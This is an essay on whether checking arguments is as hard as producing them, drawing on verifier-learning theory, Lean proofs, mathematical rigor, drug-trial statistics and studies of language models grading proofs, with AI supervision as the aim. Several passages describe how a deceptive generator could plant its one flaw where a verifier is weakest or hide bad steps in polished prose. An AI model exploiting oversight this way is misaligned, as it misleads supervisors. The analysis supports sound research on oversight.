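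A verifier that soundly checks each step of an argument can be turned into a solver by trying possible steps until the verifier accepts one, then moving on to the next. Similarly, a combination lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 settings, but a thief who hears a click whenever a wheel reaches the right digit needs at most 40 tries. If there is only one approved argument, a solver can also be turned into a verifier, since anyone who can generate that argument can compare a submitted one with it. Verifying and solving are therefore provably equivalent when the verifier is sound at each step, there is one approved argument, and the set of possible steps is small.

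A verifier that judges only finished arguments gives no such feedback on individual steps. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with Unique-SAT, in which the solver must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true, knowing that exactly one assignment works. For example, "(A or B) and (not-A or B) and (A or not-B)" is true only if A and B are both true. Each step of an argument sets one variable. At the end, the verifier checks that every variable has a value, that none has two, and that every clause is true. This check is quick even for long formulas, and it makes the verifier both complete and overall sound.

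Finding the assignment seems much harder, because 100 variables have 2^100, or about 10^30, possible assignments. Knowing that there is only one solution doesn't help much, as Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1985. They found a way to add random conditions to any formula that has solutions, so that a single solution remains often enough to be useful. A fast method for Unique-SAT would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. If no such method exists, as most computer scientists believe, nobody can turn this easy verifier into a fast solver.

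To be stepwise sound on the same formulas, a verifier would have to reject "A is false" as soon as it appeared, before the other variables had values and before any clause had failed. It could do this only if it already had A's value in the solution or computed it.

So a stepwise sound verifier has to reject more than errors. Suppose the task is to prove that √2 is not a ratio of two whole numbers, and the one approved proof begins by supposing that √2 equals a/b. "The square of √2 is 2" is true, and a careful reader would accept it as an opening step, but a stepwise sound verifier rejects it because the approved proof doesn't begin there. Balcan and colleagues remark that such a verifier steers the reasoner away from steps that may be legitimate but do not lead to a solution. Its answers already depend on the approved proof, so someone can recover that proof by querying it.

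A verifier that checks only whether each step is valid reveals much less about the answer. Suppose that 5 of the 50 options are valid at every step. Then there are 5^20, or about 10^14, valid arguments of 20 steps, and most of them may end somewhere other than the answer. Checking validity cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 10^20, but the number left is still about a hundred billion times the 1,000 queries that a solver would need with a stepwise sound verifier.

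The quick method also depends on how arguments are divided into steps. Balcan and colleagues point out that if one step can set all n variables of a formula at once, there are 2^n possible steps. Even a stepwise sound verifier is then easy to build, because the first step is also the finished argument, but the search takes up to 2^n queries. The steps in a policy memo are sentences, and there are far too many possible sentences to try. Searching word by word would take at most 50 million queries for a 1,000-word memo with a vocabulary of 50,000, which is feasible if the verifier is a program. But the verifier would have to determine after every word whether the text so far was the beginning of a correct memo, which is close to being able to write one.

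### Lean and the four-dimensional sphere

Mathematics already has a verifier that comes close to full robustness, though it contains almost no information about the answers. It is the kernel of Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write formal proofs. The kernel checks those proofs, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with only the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

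In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers by an internal AI model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture concerns the standard four-dimensional sphere, which is the counterpart, in five-dimensional space, of the surface of a ball. It held that any space that matches this sphere continuously, meaning point for point with no tearing in either direction, also matches it smoothly, a stricter condition that calculus requires. A single exception refutes it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the theorem proved in Lean is the negation of the conjecture, and that its proof rules out a smooth match for one particular space. A public build report shows that Lean accepted the proof with its standard axioms and no gaps. The Lean proof does not cover the papers' broader results,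 including that there are infinitely many such exceptions.

The kernel could check this proof once somebody supplied it, but it could not have found it. In principle, a blind search through all possible proofs would have reached it eventually, but there are far too many to try. The kernel also has no special rules for topology, and it checks a proof about spheres the same way it checks a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. So for formal arguments the equivalence claim is false, unless "solves the task" means only that the verdicts determine the answer or that a search with no time limit could find it.

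The lead paper reaches the result by another route, using a tool called Khovanov homology. Morrison, who helped develop the approach it follows, notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that nobody has yet written a Lean proof of this route, and invites others to use their AIs to write one. For now, the paper's argument is informal, and experts have to read it. The other proof shows that the conclusion is true, but not that the steps of this argument hold.

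Lean is not fully robust in the strict sense. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that has a definite list of axioms and is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Those statements have no proof that the kernel could accept. The kernel's soundness also depends on its code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) report that in July 2026 the maintainers repaired two errors that could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Programmers could repair both errors without knowing which theorems are true.

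People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they care about. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It advises caution with unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which it classes with attempts to mislead. In the strictest procedure, the user writes the statement in a trusted environment, and a tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. If the user has defined "smooth" wrongly, Lean will correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem. Writing the definitions takes expertise in topology, but much less than disproving the conjecture did.

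### One memo, many school districts

A formal proof and a completed assignment in Unique-SAT each contain everything a verifier needs to check them, apart from the rules and the meaning of the statement, but the memo in favour of smaller classes does not.

If a memo leaves out a deciding fact, such as whom the district could hire, it can be very easy to turn its verifier into a solver. Suppose a verifier accepted the same memo wherever the plan would work and rejected it everywhere else. Anyone could then find out whether smaller classes would help in a district by submitting the memo with that district's name on it. Because this takes only one query per district and no skill in writing arguments, such a verifier would already solve the task in the sense that matters most for supervision.

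A verifier can avoid this by rejecting the memo in every district and demanding more, such as the names and records of the teachers whom the district would hire. The generator then has to supply facts that differ between districts, and the verifier has to check them. Checking them may be much less work than writing the memo. An analyst might spend months finding forty good teachers who are willing to move, and the reader could telephone a random ten of them in an afternoon. But the plan might still fail for a reason that the memo leaves out and the reader didn't ask about, such as a shortage of classrooms.

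Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*) prove under cryptographic assumptions that efficient filters outside a language model cannot always block harmful behaviour. They also argue that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment.

The theorems about Unique-SAT and stepwise sound verifiers start from an exact definition of a right argument, which is one that satisfies a formula or matches an approved proof. Nobody has such a definition for memos about class sizes, so nobody can prove that checking them is easier than solving the problem, or that a short series of queries would always extract the answer. A fully robust verifier that did not already know the answer would need every question to have at least one argument with enough evidence to convince a careful reader, in a form that no argument for a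 false answer could imitate. Mathematicians get such arguments by writing proofs in Lean. It is an open question whether policy analysts, or AI systems that propose alignment research, could produce anything comparable.

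## Arguments that follow no fixed rules of inference

Nobody will ever rewrite most arguments in Lean, because nobody has a list of the inference steps they may use. Some informal arguments come much closer to having such a list than others, and the equivalence claim is more plausible for those that are further from having one.

A formal proof leaves its reader almost nothing to judge. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, the release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Within a day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines and two Lean organisations had certified it, although nobody had yet written the argument out for human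 readers. The formal statement still needs checking, however. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that when models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, Lean accepted many translations, but an automated check of meaning rejected most of those.

A proof in a mathematics journal skips steps and relies on the reader's training, but mathematicians who disagree about it can ask for more detail until they find the step in dispute. In 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Klowden and Tao (2026) recall in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that others pointed out a subtle flaw, and that Nelson readily accepted it and withdrew the claim. This occasionally fails. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers.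 Mochizuki rejected their reading, and his own institute's journal published the proof in 2021, but mathematicians generally have not accepted it.

New evidence can undo the conclusion of a legal or scientific argument, whereas adding premises to a valid proof never undoes its conclusion. For example, fingerprints and a motive may justify a conviction until a video shows that the suspect was in another city. Courts have rules about which evidence a jury may hear, and scientists have statistical tests. But a jury has no rule for how much a witness's nervousness should count, and scientists have none for how many odd results should overturn a well-tested theory.

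In philosophy, people also disagree about what makes a step good. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is almost always right has put $1,000 in an open box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. The closed box contains the million only if the predictor expected the player to take only that box. Some philosophers argue that the player should take both boxes, because the contents are already settled and two boxes always hold $1,000 more than the closed one alone. Others argue that she should take only the closed one, because people who do so nearly always leave with a million. Both arguments are short, but philosophers have examined them for more than fifty years and still disagree about which one contains the mistake.

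### What readers of a mathematical proof check

Many mathematicians hold that a prose proof is rigorous exactly when someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls this the standard view and asks how readers can judge a proof by it when they almost never carry out the translation. On his account, a reader who finds a step obvious has recognised it as an instance of a rule she learned in training. Otherwise, she inserts smaller steps until each one is obvious.

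Hamami's example is the step from "a² is even" to "a is even" in the textbook proof that √2 is not a ratio of two whole numbers. A student who does not see why this step holds has to prove it herself: if a were odd, it would equal 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and its square, 4k² + 4k + 1, would also be odd. Hamami concludes that filling in a step is a search for a proof, so checking a prose proof includes solving small problems.

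This gives the equivalence claim some support, because a reader who couldn't prove anything could check very little. But Hamami limits how hard these problems can be by requiring that a reader be able to fill each gap in a reasonable time, using methods that are common knowledge in the field. A proof is inadequate if one of its steps would take a typical mathematician a few days to prove. So a reader needs enough skill to fill the largest gap she allows, which may be far less than the skill needed to find the proof. She can lower the requirement further by asking the author for more detail.

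In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) defends the standard view but is puzzled that it works. A formal derivation of even a simple theorem can take thousands of steps, and one wrong step invalidates it. A reader with a 1 percent chance of misjudging each step would get through a 400-step proof without a mistake less than 2 percent of the time. Mathematicians seem to be much more reliable than that.

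Avigad's explanation is that mathematicians write proofs in ways that make mistakes easy to catch. For example, they state intermediate results as generally as they can, which gives readers more chances to find a counterexample. Suppose a proof relies on the rule (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ for operations whose order matters. An experienced reader will be suspicious at once, and can refute the rule with three objects in a row. Swapping the first two twice changes nothing, and neither does swapping the last two twice. The rule therefore implies that making one swap and then the other, and repeating the pair, also changes nothing, but this moves every object to a new place. Mathematicians also offer several routes to the same result. If three independent routes each have a 25 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in 64.

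These habits depend on authors who want readers to find their errors. A generator rewarded for persuading could hide a bad step in a long calculation, or offer three routes to a result that all rely on the same mistake. Avigad may well have explained why ordinary mathematics is reliable, but a fully robust verifier also has to withstand arguments written to defeat these habits.

Avigad's critics doubt that translating an informal proof into a formal derivation is routine. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* replies to him that if an informal proof is more than an abbreviated string of symbols, the translation is a creative act. A reader who wanted to be certain would then sometimes have to do original work, and checking would overlap more with solving.

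### How errors survive

Even when the author is honest, readers seldom check everything. Klowden and Tao describe a "smell" by which experienced mathematicians judge a proof before examining its steps. This works fairly well on human authors, because people with poor intuition tend to make enough superficial mistakes to arouse suspicion. But readers often do only minimal checking when an argument is plausible, and are very sceptical of surprising claims even when the proof is correct.

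Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, met that scepticism in 2026 after submitting a proof that no 3 by 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one and that Fukui's was very unlikely to be an exception, and suggested writing the proof in Lean. Fukui spent months on this, with AI agents doing most of the typing, and discovered that the last step relied on a claim the manuscript had never proved. The reviewer had guessed correctly, but would have responded the same way to a sound proof by the same author.

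By contrast, readers may check a trusted author's arguments too little. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, found years after publishing an important paper that one of its key lemmas was false. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the error. Voevodsky's explanation was that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for every application, so the results that depended on the false one survived. Nautilus, a science magazine, counts two errors in about 60 of his papers. The other was in a paper he wrote in 1989, and in that case the claim itself was false.

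Language models make the smell test less useful because they can surround a bad step with polished prose. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) warns that proofs from language models are often wrong, typically in very subtle ways, and argues that mathematicians who report such proofs should supply a formal version. The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli uses the term "simil-proof" for an apparent proof that has no obvious errors but may be fallacious. A fully robust verifier would have to reject every incorrect simil-proof, even though Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that some have been exceptionally valuable to mathematicians.

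However, the verifier would not need to know whether the theorem was true, because every fallacious proof contains a step that does not follow from what came before. Someone who tries to write that step out in full will get stuck there, as Fukui did.

### A flawless argument for a useless drug

Outside deductive reasoning, an argument can reach a false conclusion without a bad step. Suppose researchers test a drug that does nothing. They randomly assign 100 patients to the drug and 100 to a placebo. Within a week, 44 patients in the drug group recover, compared with 30 in the placebo group. A standard test gives p = 0.04, which means that if the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about 4 percent of such trials. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, which the researchers set before the trial. They report everything honestly and conclude that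 the drug works, but the groups differed only because more of the patients who would have recovered anyway were, by chance, assigned to the drug.

A reviewer who checks the randomisation, the counts and the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. She might reasonably object that p = 0.04 is weak evidence. But even at a threshold of 0.001, about one useless drug in 2,000 would seem to help, and no finite trial eliminates the risk.

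Such errors can be common. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that works. At a threshold of 0.05, about 80 working drugs will pass, and so will about 22 useless ones. More than a fifth of the favourable reports are then false, although every researcher was honest and careful. If every drug that passed went through a second trial of the same kind, about 64 working drugs would pass again, usually with at most one useless drug.

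The equivalence claim holds only if every right argument has a wrong counterpart that looks just as good, and such counterparts exist here. A second drug could work and produce exactly the same numbers in its trial, so that the two reports differ only in the name of the drug. A verifier that never accepts a false conclusion has to reject the first report, so it can accept the second only if it has information about the drugs that is not in the reports. It could reject both and require larger trials, but a useless drug can by luck produce any result that a working drug can. For questions that only trials can answer, the verifier must therefore either reject every argument or already be able to tell which drugs work.

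The equivalence claim is strongest here, but nobody should expect to build the verifier it describes. Even the researchers don't know that their drug is useless. To reject their report, the verifier would need information that the best-informed honest generator lacks, and careful reading would not supply it. Requiring a verifier to reject all false conclusions is much more demanding than requiring it to reject bad reasoning, and it is unreasonable for questions like this one. A supervisor can reasonably demand that the verifier reject arguments that misreport or omit evidence, or that claim more than the evidence supports, but she then has to accept that some of the conclusions will be false. If the researchers had concluded only that the trial favours the drug, and that about one such result in five is a fluke, they would have been right.

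Even the weaker demand can't be met by reading the text closely. A company that runs twenty trials of a useless drug has about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them will favour the drug at the 0.05 threshold. If it publishes only that trial, its report may match an honest report of a single trial word for word. The reviewer can guard against this without knowing anything about the drug, by insisting that companies register every trial before it begins and then checking the register, but she has to know that companies might report selectively. Medical researchers learned this from experience, and in newer fields a generator may be able to mislead its readers in ways that nobody has noticed yet.

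### Learning a verifier from correct arguments

A developer who cannot write down the rules of good argument might hope a verifier will learn them from examples. Balcan and colleagues, who also showed when a verifier can be turned into a generator, calculate how many examples this takes. They assume a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, although the learner doesn't know which. The learner sees only correct arguments. Each example pairs a question with one argument, drawn at random from a set of correct arguments that may be very large.

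Their learner discards every candidate that rejects any of the examples, then accepts a new argument only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The resulting verifier is always sound because the perfect candidate accepts every example and so is never discarded, and its rejection alone is enough to reject an argument. At first the verifier rejects nearly everything, because some of the remaining candidates are too strict. As more examples arrive, the learner discards these candidates and the verifier accepts more correct arguments.

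Suppose the developer wants a probability of at least 1 − δ of getting a verifier that accepts at least a share 1 − η of the correct arguments on all but a share ε of questions. Then (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε) examples are enough, a number roughly proportional to the number of candidates. With a million candidates and 95 percent confidence, about 14 million examples are enough for a verifier that accepts half of the correct arguments on 90 percent of questions. The task is far easier if each question has only a few correct arguments and the learner sees all of them, because it can then infer that every other argument is wrong. Then (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε questions are enough. With a million candidates and the same confidence, about 170 questions produce a verifier that judges every argument correctly on 90 percent of questions.

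No method can avoid the larger number in the worst case. To prove this, Balcan and colleagues construct an example with a single question and divide all the possible arguments into as many groups as there are candidates, say 1,000. Each candidate rejects a different group and accepts the rest. One group, picked at random, contains wrong arguments, and the arguments in all the other groups are right. The learner sees only right arguments. Each one shows that its own group is right but gives no information about which of the remaining groups is wrong.

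After 250 examples the learner has cleared at most 250 groups. A verifier that accepts half of the right arguments must accept arguments from about 500 groups. At least 250 of these must be among the 750 or more uncleared groups, so the chance that they include the wrong group is at least one in three. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates. If the learner must choose one of the 1,000 candidates, soundness alone requires just as many examples, because after 500 examples at least 500 candidates still fit and only one of them is sound.

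The learner needs far fewer examples when the wrong arguments have something in common. Suppose there are n possible rules of inference, and an argument is correct if it uses only rules from some subset that the learner doesn't know. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, which is more than a million when n is 20, but the number of examples needed is only proportional to n. The learner collects the rules that appear in correct arguments and accepts any new argument that uses only those. If a rule has not appeared after many examples, it is probably rare in correct arguments, so rejecting the arguments that use it causes few errors. A verifier can therefore learn an unknown list of permitted steps from fairly few examples if such a list exists, but nobody has shown that one exists for informal arguments.

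The lower bound does not mean that real verifiers need impossible amounts of data. Balcan and colleagues chose groups with nothing in common, whereas real bad arguments often share features, such as leaving out unfavourable trials. Developers can also train on wrong arguments, and in the constructed example a single argument labelled "wrong" would reveal the whole wrong group. The construction also does not support the equivalence claim. Answering the question with a right argument is easy, since 999 of the 1,000 groups are right and a random pick will almost always work. Learning to verify arguments still takes hundreds of examples, because the learner sees only right ones.

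The theory's positive results also have a weakness, because they require one of the candidate verifiers to be perfect. Balcan and colleagues apply their result to choosing among K language models that act as verifiers, where the number of examples needed is proportional to K. With ten models, the method would need few examples. But if all ten make mistakes, it no longer guarantees that the chosen verifier rejects every wrong argument.

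### When competent judges disagree

Balcan and colleagues also assume a fixed standard of correctness. One philosopher would label the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem correct, and another would label it wrong. A verifier gives each argument one verdict, so it cannot match both labels. If 60 percent of competent judges would accept an argument and 40 percent would reject it, the verifier's verdict can match at most 60 percent of theirs.

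*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves a general limit of this kind. The theorem is about models that generate text, but a verdict is a one-word text, so it also covers verifiers. Let X be what the model reads and Y the output it should match, here the verdict of a judge picked at random. The reliability ceiling is R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone reads X, and I(X;Y) is how much reading X reduces that uncertainty. No model that sees only X can exceed this ceiling, however large, because processing X cannot add information about Y.

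Suppose that half of all verdicts are "accept". If the judges split 90 to 10 on every argument, the ceiling is about 0.53. If they split 60 to 40, it is about 0.03. These figures measure information, so they are lower than the rates of agreement. A verifier that always gave the majority verdict would agree with 90 percent of the judges in the first case and 60 percent in the second.

Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more information could remove and a part that depends on subjective matters with no fixed answer. Medical diagnosis belongs to the first part, since doctors can order more tests, while creative writing and open-ended advice belong to the second. The useless drug also belongs to the first, because two reviewers who disagreed about the first trial would probably agree after ten more. Readers of the memo on class sizes might disagree for both reasons. Some may expect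 a different effect on test scores, which a trial could help to settle, and others may care more about what else the money could buy. It is often hard to tell which kind of disagreement is involved. For example, many philosophers who disagree about Newcomb's problem believe that it has a right answer, which the other side has missed.

A developer can get around the disagreement by choosing a standard, such as counting an argument as right if most members of a named panel would accept it after a week's study. The verifier then has a definite target, and Majumdar's limit no longer rules out matching it. But any wrong argument that most of the panel would mistakenly accept would also count as right.

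## Checking an argument one step at a time

Supporters of step checking hope it will spare the verifier most of the work. A deductive argument with true premises and valid steps cannot have a false conclusion, so the verifier can judge the steps one by one without forming her own opinion about the answer.

A well-known puzzle shows how much this can save. Take a chessboard without two opposite corner squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, cover the remaining 62 squares exactly? They cannot, and the proof is short:

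1. Squares that share an edge have different colours, so each domino covers one black square and one white square.
2. So 31 dominoes cover 31 black squares and 31 white squares.
3. A full board has 32 squares of each colour, and opposite corners have the same colour.
4. So the cut board has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.
5. So 31 dominoes cannot cover it.

A child can check each of these steps, but finding them is harder. Most people start by placing dominoes, and their failed attempts don't prove that the next one will fail too. They lack the idea of counting colours, which a reader gets from the proof.

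If all arguments were like this one, the equivalence claim would be false. The verifier would need enough skill for the hardest step rather than for the whole task, and her work would grow only with the length of the argument. She could verify a 40-step argument with 40 checks, while someone trying to find it, with three plausible continuations at every step, would face 3^40 routes, or about 12 quintillion.

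This reply assumes that someone can check each step using only the question and the earlier steps, as Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) state in *Verify to Amplify*. They add that passing these checks does not show that the argument is making progress. A list of true remarks about chessboards would pass, so the verifier also has to check that the last step answers the question.

### How small mistakes add up

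Suppose a verifier wrongly flags a good step 1 percent of the time, independently each time, and rejects an argument if she flags any step. A correct argument of 40 steps then passes with probability 0.99^40, or about 67 percent, so she rejects about a third of correct arguments of that length. A supervisor can tolerate this error rate if the generator can rewrite the argument and resubmit it.

Missed errors are more serious. Suppose she misses only 1 percent of most kinds of bad step, but 30 percent of one kind, such as theorems applied where their conditions fail. A deceptive generator will put its only flaw in a step of that kind. The argument passes if she misses the flaw and doesn't wrongly flag any of the other 39 steps, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.99^39, or about 20 percent. If the generator submits five such arguments, at least one will pass about two times in three. Yet if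 only one ordinary mistake in a hundred is of this kind, a test on ordinary mistakes would make her look very reliable, with an average miss rate of about 1.3 percent.

She could read the argument several times and reject it if she flags any step in any reading. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses this strict rule when it tests verifiers on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written proofs with a label on every step. If she misses a certain kind of flaw 30 percent of the time in one reading, three independent readings reduce that to 2.7 percent, but she would also reject 70 percent of correct 40-step arguments. She could instead check each flagged step again and reject the argument only if she flags the step a second time. She would then reject only 0.4 percent of correct arguments, but she would miss that kind of flaw 51 percent of the time.

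These figures assume that the second reading is independent of the first. If she misjudges the same kind of step every time, rereading adds work and false alarms without catching many more errors.

### What it costs never to miss an error

Balcan and colleagues study how a verifier should balance the two kinds of mistake while it is still learning. As in their 2025 paper, the learner has a finite set of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. Here, though, arguments arrive one at a time in any order instead of at random, so the generator may react to earlier verdicts. For each argument, the learner names the first bad step or says there is none, and an expert then reveals the correct answer. If the learner names a step that is too late, or finds no flaw when there is one, it has missed an error. If it names a step that is too early, it has raised a false alarm.

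A learner that treats missed errors and false alarms as equally bad can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,000 candidates it makes at most nine mistakes. A learner that must never miss an error has to reject any step that one of the remaining candidates rejects, and it may raise 999 false alarms before it finishes learning.

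To prove this, suppose there are 1,000 possible steps, exactly one of them is bad, and each candidate rejects a different one. The cautious learner has to reject each step until the expert clears it. A learner that may miss one error accepts every step until it is wrong once and then knows which step to reject, so it avoids the cautious learner's 999 false alarms.

A learner can sometimes avoid missing errors without raising many false alarms. In a river-crossing puzzle, an argument is a list of moves, and it is correct if every move is permitted and everyone ends up across the river. A learner can start by accepting only the moves it knows are permitted and add one after each false alarm. It never misses an error, and it raises at most one false alarm per permitted move. However, the paper describes an infinite family of verifiers for which a learner that must never miss an error can keep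 raising false alarms forever.

These results concern how a developer could obtain a fully robust verifier, and they don't show that such a verifier could solve the task. The paper's other main theorem comes closer to showing this, because it explains how a weak generator and a good step verifier together make a strong solver. Suppose a model has an even chance of producing a right next step whenever the steps so far are right. Without a verifier, it would write 40 right steps in a row about once in a trillion attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model tries again after every rejection, it needs about 80 tries in all.

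For this to work, though, a "right" step must also make progress, so that the model can always complete an argument that begins with right steps. Recognising progress requires already knowing much about where the solution lies, as does accepting only the approved route. The verifier of the domino proof can check it without that knowledge, but she would be far less help to someone searching for the proof.

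Balcan and colleagues also show that false alarms can lead to missed errors. They construct a generator that proposes a hidden bad step only after the verifier rejects a good one. A developer who trains a verifier only on exchanges between this generator and a perfect verifier never sees the bad step, because a perfect verifier raises no false alarms.

### Flaws that no single step reveals

Step checking works only if a wrong argument has a bad step to find. Some flaws are hard to pin to one step.

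A proof can be correct at every step and still answer the wrong question. Suppose the question is whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, and someone instead proves that they can when the two missing corners are on the same side. That proof works because three dominoes fill the shortened row and four fill each of the others. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes a similar case from First Proof, a benchmark of ten questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. In some runs, a model replaced the polynomials in the question with a related family, which turned the question into a different problem with a known solution.

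An argument that x² ≥ x for every number x might consider two cases. If x ≥ 1, multiplying both sides by x gives x² ≥ x. If x ≤ 0, then x² ≥ 0 ≥ x. Both steps are correct, but the argument omits the numbers between 0 and 1, where the claim is false. For example, the square of 1/2 is 1/4.

An argument can fail because a word changes meaning between steps. Someone might argue in a memo that small classes raised test scores in Tennessee, that the plan will give every pupil a small class, and that scores will therefore rise. If the Tennessee classes had 15 pupils and the plan calls a class of 20 small, the first two claims can both be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

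An argument might cite a false lemma as a "standard result", such as the claim that dominoes can cover any part of a chessboard with equally many black and white squares. Suppose we remove both neighbours of a corner square, which share a colour, and two other squares of the corner's colour, leaving the corner itself. Thirty squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the corner.

In these examples a careful verifier can still name a bad step. She can find the misreading by comparing the conclusion with the question, the missing case where the argument jumps to "every number", and the change of meaning at the word "therefore". The false lemma is itself a bad step. So the first reply is still right about deductive arguments, in the sense that every wrong one contains a step that does not hold. But judging that step may require her to remember a definition from ten pages earlier,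 think of a case that nobody mentioned, or test a general claim about chessboards, so the hardest step can be much harder to check than it looks on the page.

Sometimes the flaw is in how the steps fit together. On another First Proof question, a model had to smooth a surface with corners. It showed correctly how to smooth the surface near each corner but never checked that these local fixes agreed where they overlapped. The mathematician who set the question called this kind of gap especially insidious, because the proof looks complete. A 40-step argument has 780 pairs of steps and 9,880 groups of three, so checking every combination for conflicts would take far more work than reading the argument once.

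Outside mathematics, small doubts can also add up. If each of ten steps is 95 percent likely to hold given the ones before, a reader might reasonably accept every step, even though the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 percent. She can guard against this by keeping track of her doubts as she reads, but that won't help her catch an omission, such as the memo's failure to mention hiring.

### "It is well known that"

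The generator divides the argument into steps, so it could offer a one-step proof of the domino result: "It is well known that 31 dominoes cannot cover this board." The statement is true, but a verifier who doesn't already know it would have to find the colouring argument herself to confirm it, which makes checking this proof as hard as solving the problem.

Language models write steps like this in research mathematics. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, attempt three of the First Proof questions and examined eight of its proofs. One question was whether two probability measures are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. The correct answer is no. One proof began by declaring the first measure equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". This claim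 was false, and it was the point the question was meant to test. The rest of the proof followed correctly from it.

All eight proofs failed, and each rested on a substantial claim with no justification. None contained a citation that the study could confirm as fake, so checking references would not have exposed them. The study also tried a tool that searches for phrases such as "standard argument" and asks a second model whether the claim needs support. All five of its completed warnings were correct, but they covered only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model had used a real theorem or formula where it doesn't apply, without any such phrase. To notice that, a verifier has to know the theorem's conditions and check whether the case meets them. Eight proofs by an older model can't show how common the problem is today, and the study measured its tool against its own reading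 of the proofs.

A verifier can ask for a large step to be broken into smaller ones. The grading instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) distinguish a critical error, which breaks the chain of logic, from a justification gap, where the conclusion may be correct but the argument for it is incomplete. A sound verifier has to return both for revision. It can return a step with a gap without knowing whether the claim is true, because being unable to see yet why the claim is true is reason enough.

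Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, compared step-by-step checking with reading each proof as a whole, using 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged valid or invalid, many of them written by AI systems. When a language model read each proof as a whole, it caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a form that looked rigorous. Sun then had the model write out every step in detail and record where each fact came from. Any fact from outside the proof needed its own proof or an exact citation. If the model could neither complete a step nor find a definite error in it, the step stayed open, and a proof with steps still open at the end did not pass.

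This procedure rejected all 10 invalid proofs, but it also failed to verify 3 of the valid ones. One of those 3 relied on a certain kind of group being "linear", which roughly means that matrices can represent it. Specialists take this for granted, but the general definition does not guarantee it, so the model did not accept the step. The perfect score on invalid proofs is encouraging but rests on few cases. A verifier that missed one invalid proof in five would still catch all 10 about 11 percent of the time.

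Splitting an argument into smaller steps also gives the verifier more to judge. If each of 40 steps is split into five, she has 200 to check, and if she wrongly flags 1 percent of correct steps, she will reject 87 percent of correct arguments of this length. To do no worse than before the split, she can wrongly flag only about 0.2 percent of the smaller steps. Splitting therefore helps only when it makes each step much easier to judge.

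The verifier's work also depends on who splits the argument into steps. Sun's model filled the gaps itself, so it had to solve a small problem at each step, as Hamami's readers of mathematical proofs do. A generator that supplies the details spares the verifier this work. In mathematics, the generator can keep adding detail until every step is obvious, but the claim that a district can hire forty good teachers breaks down into facts about particular people rather than obvious steps.

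### Grading flawed olympiad solutions

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well language models notice flaws in long proofs. The researchers prepared 48 solutions, most with deliberate errors, to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Logical gaps were the most common error, followed by misapplied theorems. Experts and 20 language models marked each solution from 0 to 7.

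The study's main measure of agreement is 1 when two markers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and it penalises large disagreements most. Two experts marking independently scored 0.76. When the models had a correct reference solution and the official marking scheme, the best reached 0.69, just under the 0.70 the study treats as the minimum for automated marking. Without these aids, the best reached 0.53.

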